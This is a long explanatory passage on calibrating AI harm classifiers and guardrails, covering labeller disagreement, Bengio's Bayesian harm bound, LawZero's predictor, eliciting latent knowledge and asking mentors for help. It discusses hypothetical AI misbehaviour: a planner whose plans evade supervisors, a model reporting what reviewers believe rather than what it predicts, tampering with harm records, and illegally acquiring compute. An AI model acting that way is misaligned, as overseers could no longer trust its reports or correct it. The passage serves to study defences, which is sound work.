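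People also disagree on simpler questions, such as whether an exchange with a chat model is harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same exchanges and agreed on 92.6% of them, but one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. A classifier calibrated to the first person's labels would give scores about 56% higher on average than one calibrated to the second's.

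One solution is to predict the share of people who would call a case harmful. One label per case is enough if it comes from a randomly chosen person, because the probability of a harmful label then equals that share, and a classifier trained with a proper loss learns to predict it. Taking a majority vote changes the target. If one person in five would call a request harmful, a majority of five random labellers will do so only 5.8% of the time. A threshold of 10% therefore blocks the request if the developer trained the classifier on single labels, but allows it if they trained it on majority votes.

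For the same reason, majority labels are a poor test of a classifier that predicts disagreement. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, 2022) used a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. They built a perfect predictor that gave the exact share of votes for each answer. Its most likely answer always matched the majority, so its accuracy was 100%, but its average confidence was about 75%. Its expected calibration error was therefore 25%, worse than the 14% of an ordinary trained model.

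In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured how much miscalibration remains after recalibration on majority labels. The study covered three image classifiers, tested on photos with about 51 labels each, and three language models, tested on two parts of the dataset that Baan and colleagues used. For each of the nine combinations of model and data, Dogah fitted one temperature to majority labels and another to the full distribution of votes, then compared the resulting predictions with the votes on separate cases. The temperature fitted to majority labels did worse in all nine, with an average difference in squared error of 0.079 for language and 0.003 for images. The temperatures fitted to the votes were 1.26 to 3.48 times as high, so models recalibrated on majority labels were still too confident about cases that divide people.

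The test data may partly explain the difference for language. The dataset consists of sentence pairs on which an earlier group of labellers had disagreed, whereas Dogah fitted the majority-label temperature on a separate validation set. The models were also right only 50% to 53% of the time on one part of the dataset. None of the models was large, and the labels did not concern harm.

Bisharat and colleagues did use harm labels in their cyberbullying study, and found that recalibration solves much of the problem. They measured the squared error between a model's predictions and the votes, and estimated the lowest error possible with only five votes per comment. Temperature scaling on majority labels closed half the gap between the original model and that limit. A 12-parameter adjustment fitted to the votes closed 67%, and training on the votes as well brought this to 70%. The adjustment worked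 almost equally well when fitted with one vote per comment instead of five. On two other datasets, about irony and abuse, it did not improve on temperature scaling.

A threshold on the predicted share of votes has a clear meaning, but it concerns labellers' opinions. A score of 0.2 means one labeller in five would call the request harmful, not that the request has a 20% chance of hurting someone. The operator also has to decide whose opinions count. On the irony dataset, which recorded labellers' gender, predicting the distribution of votes matched both men's and women's judgements better than predicting the majority label. It didn't narrow the gap between the two groups, because a shared model gives one prediction per comment for both groups.

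### Harms that appear years later

Some harms take years to appear, though they are obvious once they do. For example, an AI agent may write software with a security flaw that nobody exploits for a long time. If only 10% of the eventual harms come to light within a year, labels collected after one year miss the other 90%, and a classifier calibrated to those labels gives a true risk of 5% a score of 0.5%.

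The operator may be able to estimate *m* here. If 10% of harms in records from earlier years appeared within the first year, the operator can divide the score by 0.1 to recover the 5%. This assumes that harms from current systems will appear at the same pace as harms from systems several years older. The delays discussed under drift slow learning by days or weeks, but a delay of years can be longer than the operator uses the classifier.

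### Harms that have never happened

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so there is no past frequency to compare a classifier's score with. Harms that are too rare to sample do have a frequency, even if nobody can label enough cases to measure it. A classifier trained only on recorded outcomes would give an unprecedented catastrophe a score of zero, and one trained on experts' estimates would reproduce those estimates.

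The essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that probability estimates for unprecedented catastrophes depend on the forecaster's framework, meaning the concepts in which they express their theories. By contrast, forecasters who start from different assumptions end up with similar probabilities that an asteroid will cause human extinction, because routine observations of orbits bear directly on that risk. A theory in which AI eventually causes a catastrophe and a theory in which it never does may both predict that nothing terrible has happened so far. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two theories by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to it. If they gave it about the same probability, the ratio is close to 1 and the forecaster's original odds hardly change.

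The original odds depend on the framework because forecasters tend to give simpler theories more weight, and which theory is simpler depends on the concepts used to state it. In the essay's example, Nick Bostrom compares developing advanced AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition, while Eliezer Yudkowsky compares it to an approaching asteroid. The essay also argues that new evidence can push the two views further apart. If an AI model finds many unknown software flaws, one side may conclude that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it, while the other may see a useful warning that will lead governments to act.

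Forecasters can average over many theories instead of choosing one, but this narrows their disagreement without removing it. Suppose one theory puts the risk at 10% and another at 0.1%. A forecaster who gives the first theory 80% of the weight estimates about 8%, and one who gives it 20% estimates about 2%, so a threshold of 5% would still lead them to different decisions. According to the essay, moderate theories don't necessarily keep the average stable, because changing the framework can shift the weight of whole groups of theories at once.

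A better answer is to question whether the evidence is uninformative. If one theory implies a constant 10% risk of catastrophe each year and another implies 0.1%, then 20 years without a catastrophe favour the second by about eight to one. The essay's argument is strongest for theories that predict the same events right up to the catastrophe. It recommends looking for precursors, which are observable events that must come before the catastrophe and whose meaning both sides agree on in advance. One example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources. If evidence about precursors favoured the low-risk theory by 100 to one, the two forecasters' estimates would fall from 8% and 2% to about 0.5% and 0.1%.

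Precursors that occur often enough can also supply labels for a classifier, but estimating the probability that a precursor leads to a catastrophe would still require judgement.

Some harms also lack reliable labels because of how they are defined. Existential catastrophe, for example, is often defined as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No labeller could apply this definition with certainty, because a recovery could always come after the record ends. An operator can instead choose an event that people can check, such as more than a certain number of deaths within a year, but the classifier then predicts that event rather than permanent loss.

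### Plans that nobody can test

In December 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture discussed whether AI could help people supervise plans like these. Christiano described a model with two parts. One proposes plans, and the other answers people's questions about what a plan would do. People use the answers to judge the plans, and also judge how accurate the answers are. These judgements are used to train both parts.

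Alfour asked how anyone could know that the supervising part was well calibrated about plans too dangerous to carry out. In his example, people and the supervising part can judge a plan's effects up to a day ahead. The planning part learns to avoid plans that go wrong within a day, then becomes able to plan years ahead. It proposes a plan that will cause a disaster much later, and the supervisors approve it.

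Christiano objected that the example left out how the planning part gains an ability that the supervising part lacks, though he didn't call the example impossible. Both parts learn from the same data, including the results of any experiments, so whatever improves one should be able to improve the other. He also expected training to correct any systematic over- or underconfidence in the supervising part. He accepted that neither part would have practical experience of world-destroying plans. He wanted the supervising part's answers to be at least as accurate as the planning part's implicit beliefs.

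The label-error formula supports Christiano's claim about confidence, but only relative to the labels. If people mark 3% of some kind of plan as dangerous and the supervising part gives these plans a score of 10%, training will bring the score down towards 3%, even if 5% of the plans are in fact dangerous. The expected cross-entropy on the labels is 0.140 at the correct score of 5%, which is higher than the 0.135 at 3%.

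The formula also shows how Alfour's example could happen. If people miss 10% of the dangers in one-day plans and 90% of those in plans that last for years, a true risk of 10% becomes a score of 9% for the first and 1% for the second. A threshold of 5% then stops the short plan and allows the long one. But the formula doesn't show that people must miss a larger share of the dangers in longer plans. Christiano's proposal is meant to prevent this by giving people better help as the plans become harder to judge. The scores of plans unlike any in the training data depend on how the network extrapolates, which the formula doesn't determine.

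### What the model predicts and what a person would conclude

Christiano said his own work focused on cases where the planning part implicitly understands a consequence but the supervising part doesn't use that understanding in its answers. The problem of getting a model to report what it actually predicts is called eliciting latent knowledge.

Suppose an agent proposes a backup script and predicts internally that the files will end up on a public server, but the code is too long for a human reviewer to notice this. A classifier built from the model could report the model's own prediction that the script will leak data, or it could report what the reviewer would conclude, that the script is harmless.

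Reporting the planning part's beliefs and predicting the reviewers' labels give the same answers wherever reviewers are right, so correct labels on easy cases cannot show which one the classifier has learned. Christiano noted that training can always arrive at a report of the planning part's beliefs, and will produce something else only if the alternative has a lower loss. Predicting the reviewers does have a lower loss if their labels contain consistent mistakes. Calibration tests based on those labels favour a classifier that predicts the reviewers for the same reason.

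### Helping people to judge

Giving the labeller AI assistance can improve the labels, but it lowers *m* only if it exposes harms that the labeller would have missed. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on human feedback made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. An assistant like that could raise *m* instead.

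*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a setup in which two AI advisers discuss a question and a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, makes the final decision. When the advisers agreed, GPT-4o-mini adopted their answer in at least 99.5% of cases, so it almost never corrected a mistake they shared.

This study measured the calibration of the advisers' confidence during the discussion, but not of the final verdict. The advisers were well calibrated when they kept or recovered a correct answer, with a calibration score of about 0.10, where lower is better. When they held on to a wrong answer or abandoned a correct one, the score was about 0.50. The judge was also a model, so the results don't show how well a human judge would do.

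### Learning from easy cases

Another approach is to train a classifier on cases that people can label reliably, in the hope that it will also work on harder ones. Researchers test whether it does by using problems that are hard for the classifier but have known answers.

Canavan and colleagues trained a linear probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to separate safe from malicious computer commands. With a 70-billion-parameter language model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, though its training data contained no commands. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell to 0.67.

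The researchers measured accuracy and ranking in most tests, and in one they also measured relative confidence. That test mixed solutions to mathematics problems, which are right or wrong, with political value statements, which have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics solutions and intermediate scores to the political statements. For every method that used no labels on the target task, the mathematics problems accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores, where 50% would mean equal confidence about both. This is evidence of overconfidence about questions with no correct answer, but it doesn't measure calibration.

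### Weak teachers and strong students

In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model (the teacher) labels the data and a stronger model (the student) trains on those labels. The teacher stands in for people who supervise a system more capable than they are. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that the student can become more accurate than the teacher but usually remains less accurate than a model trained on correct labels. The paper tries to close this gap by using a model's internal activations to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. It also cites evidence that the teacher's confident mistakes can completely destabilise the student when the test data differ from the training data.

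*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares models by accuracy. On three tasks, the weak teacher was right 79% to 84% of the time, and the strong model trained on correct labels was right 90% to 93% of the time.

A student can be more accurate than its teacher and still have badly calibrated probabilities. Suppose every case is either certainly harmful or certainly harmless, and the teacher mislabels a random 20% of them. A student that learns the label frequencies scores every harmful case 0.8 and every harmless case 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies every case correctly, even though each probability is off by 0.2. With a threshold of 0.04, it flags every case, including the harmless ones. Real teachers' mistakes are not random, so real students do worse, but even in this simple case high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a low threshold on harm will work.

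### Eliciting knowledge without labels

Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels from people or from a weaker model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization, a method that searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that obey simple logical rules. One such rule is that two different answers to a sum cannot both be right. The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step the model labels one more example using the others, and the algorithm repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the whole set becomes more coherent, and sometimes even if it doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

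| Task | Accuracy with supplied labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising truthful answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Choosing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The supplied labels were correct answers for three of the tasks and one person's opinion of each example for the task in the third row. People were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so the method brought out an ability that human labels would not have taught. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet using a reward model built without human labels. It matched the average score of a version trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

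The main measure was accuracy. For harmless replies, accuracy meant agreement with a majority of four people, so this test cannot show whether the method finds harms that people miss.

The method works only for concepts that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. An operator's harm policy may contain distinctions that are no more prominent in the model than that one.

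Canavan and colleagues found that labels can also follow a more prominent concept instead of the intended one. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. In a test of identifying sexually explicit online comments, all but one of the methods that worked without labels for the task tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness. The researchers did not test internal coherence maximization, but they tested a method that takes less computation and produces labels of similar accuracy.

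Rare harms were also hard to detect. When 99% or 100% of the training commands were safe, no unsupervised method separated safe from malicious commands with an AUROC above 0.75. Combining several methods improved detection in some tests, but not reliably.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why coherence can raise accuracy. The most coherent behaviour is the one to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability as a whole, and choosing it limits overfitting in the same way as a preference for simple explanations. But a human reviewer's verdicts, including the mistakes, may be just as coherent as the model's own predictions, so coherence alone doesn't guarantee that the model reports what it predicts rather than what a person would conclude.

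Coherence also doesn't establish the base rate of harm. When comparing two replies, exactly one is better, so half of the possible claims are true by construction, but no such rule fixes the share of ordinary requests that are harmful. An operator could correct the scores with Platt scaling or a base-rate adjustment, but both require information about how often harm occurs, which the missing labels would have provided. Canavan and colleagues warn that where no correct labels exist, a method of this kind can fail without anyone noticing until the failure is catastrophic.

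## Deciding by a cautious bound, or by asking for help

An operator has to decide what the system does even when a score may be wrong and there is no label to check it against. The operator can compare the threshold with an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a single estimate. Alternatively, the operator can have the system abstain, or ask someone who knows the answer, whenever it can't judge a case.

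### The worst plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of hypotheses about how the world works. Each one assigns a probability to every possible observation and a probability of harm to every proposed action. By Bayes' rule, each hypothesis has a posterior weight proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data. The paper's guardrail looks for a hypothesis that is plausible by this measure and predicts high harm, and it rejects the action if the predicted probability of harm exceeds the threshold.

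The paper compares the hypotheses to a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote fails if that member is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is never lower than the right member's. Real hypotheses are not equally plausible, so the operator has to decide how implausible a hypothesis must be before the guardrail ignores it.

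Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder. The folder probably holds spare copies (weight 0.90), in which case deleting it has a 0.001 chance of causing harm. Other programs may still use it (weight 0.09, chance of harm 0.02), or it may be the only backup (weight 0.01, chance of harm 0.9).

| Rule | Harm probability used | Decision at a threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all hypotheses | 0.012 | allow |
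| Worst hypothesis with a weight of at least 5% | 0.02 | allow |
| Worst hypothesis with a weight of at least 1% | 0.9 | reject |

The decision depends entirely on whether a 1% chance that the folder is the only backup is enough to block the deletion, and it isn't if the operator trusts the weights. A threshold of 0.05 means that a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so the expected loss is 0.0117 × 19 = 0.22 for allowing the deletion and 0.99 for blocking it. The cautious rule therefore does worse on average by its own weights, but it offers a guarantee about the true hypothesis, whichever that is.

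### What the theorems guarantee

The paper's first result uses a rule without a fixed cut-off. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its harm probability, then uses the harm probability of the hypothesis with the largest product. For the folder, the products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.009. The largest belongs to the only-backup hypothesis, so this rule also selects that hypothesis, and the guardrail rejects the action.

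The result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that the hypotheses form a countable set and all differ, and that the true one has a prior weight above zero. The selected harm probability is then at least as high as the true one once there are enough data. The proof takes two steps. With enough data, the true hypothesis has the highest weight, *w**. Let *h** be its harm probability, and let *w* and *h* belong to the selected hypothesis. Then

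*w** · *h* ≥ *w* · *h* ≥ *w** · *h**,

because *w** is the highest weight and *w* · *h* is the largest product. Dividing by *w** gives *h* ≥ *h**.

The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and the rule can fail with less. If the only-backup hypothesis were true but its weight were still 0.0001, its product would be 0.00009, and the rule would use 0.02 instead of 0.9.

An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so they are not independent draws. For such data, Bengio and colleagues rank the hypotheses from highest to lowest weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The guardrail uses the highest harm probability among the kept hypotheses. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this highest probability is never below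 the true probability of harm, at any step and for any action.

The proof uses the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's weight, which never rises on average as data arrive. The paper compares it to a share price from which nobody can expect to profit. If the three folder hypotheses started with equal weights, the reciprocal started at 3. The chance that it ever reaches 60 is at most 3/60, or 5%, since otherwise someone could buy at 3, sell at 60 and make money on average. So with at least 95% probability, the true hypothesis's weight always stays above 1/60, and a guardrail with α below 1/60 never drops it.

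This limits the choice of cut-off α. With three hypotheses of equal prior probability, a 1% cut-off gives about 97% confidence, while a 5% cut-off gives only 85%. With a thousand such hypotheses, 95% confidence requires a cut-off below 0.005%, so a hypothesis with a weight of one in 20,000 can block an action.

Conformal risk control limits only the average loss, and only for new cases from the same source as the calibration sample. The Bayesian bound covers all actions at once, so an agent can search through a million candidate actions without invalidating it, if the guardrail computes the probabilities exactly.

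The bound can also guard against tampering with the records of harm. Suppose one hypothesis defines harm by what really happened and another by what the records show. Both predict the same data while the records are accurate, so with a small enough α the guardrail keeps both. If tampering is harmful under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block even the first attempt to tamper. This doesn't help when the labels were wrong from the start, because the data then favour the hypothesis about the records.

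### Tests on an exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a hypothesis. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit, so the agent's goal of seeking reward conflicts with safety. An episode ends after 25 steps, or earlier if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

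The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. A guardrail that averaged over the hypotheses prevented all explosions at strict thresholds but allowed many at looser ones. The bound for dependent data rejected almost everything when α was near 0 and almost nothing when α was near 1. For values in between, its results were similar to those of the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. The product rule was about as cautious as the bound with a low α.

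A guardrail included for comparison had access to the true hypothesis. It still allowed many explosions at a threshold of 0.1, because an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of an explosion. A limit on each action therefore has to account for how many actions the agent will take.

The researchers also checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, the bound with a large α was usually too low, so most of the overestimates came from safer arms.

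These tests show no clear advantage over the simple average, even though the true hypothesis was always on the list and the computer could calculate every weight exactly, neither of which would be true for an operator.

### Objections to the bound

Both theorems require the true hypothesis to be among those considered. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen when it isn't, using an example like a fair coin with two hypotheses, one that heads comes up 60% of the time and one that it comes up 40% of the time. The weights swing forever between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other. With independent data, the weight concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, but a close hypothesis can still be wrong about a rare harm. Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, like the stories people tell before a risky decision about what could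 go wrong. Such bounds might not need any hypothesis that describes the whole world correctly.

The weights are also hard to compute. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that Bayesian methods need a prior that includes the truth, at least approximately, and a world simple enough for the calculation. A short list of possible worlds meets both conditions but is seldom realistic. The proposed answer is to train a neural network to estimate the weights. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such estimates can approach the exact values with more computation, without unlimited data, so safety could improve as computers become more powerful.

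The 2024 paper acknowledges that this reply leaves two difficulties. Finding all the hypotheses that pass the cut-off is much harder than estimating the weights. The agent might also learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates, which would bring back the selection problem that the exact bound avoids.

The bound may also block nearly everything, as it did for low values of α in the experiment. More data may not help, because some simple hypotheses could fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. The paper leaves this problem open but suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

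### LawZero's predictor

In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build such a guardrail. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The predictor is a network trained to estimate posterior probabilities for statements in ordinary language, using data that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true".

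The new guardrail uses the predictor's own estimate, which corresponds to the average in the folder example, rather than searching for the worst plausible hypothesis. It compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it doesn't, and the system withholds the answer if the increase reaches a limit. Suppose the same test applied to the folder, and the chance of harm were 0.1% if the agent left it alone. Deleting it would raise the chance to 1.17%, which multiplies the odds by about 12. A guardrail that allowed less than a tenfold increase in the odds would block the deletion, although the average is well below 0.05. It would also block an action that raised the risk from one in a million to 12 in a million, so this limit doesn't correspond to a threshold based on how bad each kind of error would be.

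Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They group predictors by training loss and consider what fraction of each group is dangerous before training. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the largest such fraction times the factor by which training can increase it. If the fraction were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They don't measure either number, but they argue that both are small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers.

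The proof doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computation, or hazards that even the exact posterior would miss. The authors recommend a safety margin for approximation errors. If the predictor is almost always within 0.01 of the exact posterior, a system with a threshold of 0.05 should allow only actions that score below 0.04.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. According to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026), the organisation's immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to existing models, but it hasn't settled on the form of its eventual product. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

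### Chow's rule for when to abstain

A guardrail that rejects an action needs a fallback. LawZero's design assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative choice, but stopping can itself be dangerous, for example if an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records. Asking for help is a third option, besides proceeding and stopping.

In the 1950s the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should refuse to name one. If every wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs *d*, the machine should refuse whenever its most likely answer has a probability below 1 − *d*. For harm, let *a* and *b* again be the costs of a false alarm and a missed harm, and let *r* be the cost of asking someone who always gives the right answer. For a case with a probability of harm *p*, asking is cheaper than either allowing or blocking when

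*r*/*b* < *p* < 1 − *r*/*a*.

With *a* = 1, *b* = 19 and *r* = 0.1, the system should ask whenever the probability is between about 0.5% and 90%. The folder's average of 1.2% is in this range. Asking has a loss of 0.1, while allowing the deletion has an expected loss of 0.22, so an operator who trusts the average would ask about this action even without a cautious bound.

Chow's rule depends on calibrated probabilities, so it doesn't help with a strange request that gets a default score near the base rate. For such requests, the system needs some other sign that the score is unreliable.

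### Learning from a mentor when mistakes are permanent

Plaut and colleagues use distance from earlier cases as that sign. In their setting, an agent receives a series of *T* inputs, and for each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole series. The agent never learns how risky an action was. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the series minus its own.

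The aim is for regret to approach zero as the series gets longer, while the agent asks about a shrinking share of inputs. This aim is much stricter than the guarantees for adaptive thresholds, which limit an average. An agent with a 0.1% risk at each step has a low average risk, but its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about one in 22,000.

The agent also needs a reason to think that advice about one input applies to another. The paper assumes what it calls local generalization. Let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's action for input *x*, and μ(*x*, *y*) the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action *y*. Then for some constant *L*,

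|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · (distance between *x* and *x*′).

Copying what the mentor did in a similar case is therefore nearly as safe as copying what the mentor would do now.

This assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks about a vanishing share of inputs is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They divide the range of inputs into many sections and choose which action is safe in each one independently, so the agent can't use advice about one section to decide what to do in another. Suppose there are a million inputs, 10,000 sections and *L* = 1, and the agent asks about 1,000 inputs. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action adds an average risk of one in 40,000, and the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding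 catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. To keep learning, it asks the mentor about some inputs at random. For the rest, it picks a policy according to the weights and takes that policy's action only if the mentor chose the same action for a sufficiently similar input. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The learning limits how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the similarity test limits how dangerous each disagreement can be.

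When there are two possible actions and each input is described by *n* numbers, the bound on regret shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)), and the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). The table gives both bounds for a million inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing each input | Regret | Share of inputs the agent asks about |
|---|---|---|
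| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 97% |

These are upper bounds, so an agent might ask for help less often in practice. But language models represent text with thousands of numbers, and with that many dimensions the bounds are almost uninformative for a series of any realistic length. In principle, an operator could use a more compact description of the inputs, if one exists for which local generalization holds.

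The method avoids Bayesian inference about the world, but it has a weakness similar to the one its authors find in Bayesian methods, because the mentor's true policy has to be in the class that the agent considers. This is probably a milder requirement than having the true model of the world in the class, since a mentor's behaviour may be easier to describe than the world.

The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor. A mentor with a 0.01% risk at each of 10,000 steps has a 37% chance of getting through all of them safely, and the agent can at best be expected to match that. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications without one. That would exclude many of the harms that have no reliable labels, such as the effects of a plan nobody can judge.

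The 2024 paper covers agents whose mistakes are permanent but whose other actions don't affect how they are judged later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to worlds that an agent's actions can permanently change. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in states close to those where it asked relevant questions earlier, and asks for help in other states.

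### Recognising when to ask

The theory assumes that distance between inputs shows when advice no longer applies. Experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin, tested how agents can recognise this in practice. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand wall, so an agent may learn to run to the wall instead of looking for the coin. In the test levels, the coin is elsewhere.

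In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), such an agent could ask for help from an expert, a second agent trained on the test levels. The agent asked whenever its probabilities for the possible moves showed enough uncertainty, for example when even the most likely move had a low probability. The researchers fitted the thresholds to the original game, setting them at percentiles of the values seen there. With any of the five measures of uncertainty tested, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and the measures did not differ significantly.

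In CoinRun and a similar maze game, Plaut and his collaborators found that sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs failed to recognise the change. A simple rule of asking for help after spending a while on a level without solving it worked better. A likely reason is that a test level contains the same objects as a training level, so little looks unusual except the coin's position. But an agent that has run to the wall without finishing the level has clear evidence that something is wrong.

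The rule works in these games because the agent can waste time without doing any damage. An agent that deleted the only backup on its first step would finish the task quickly and never ask for help.
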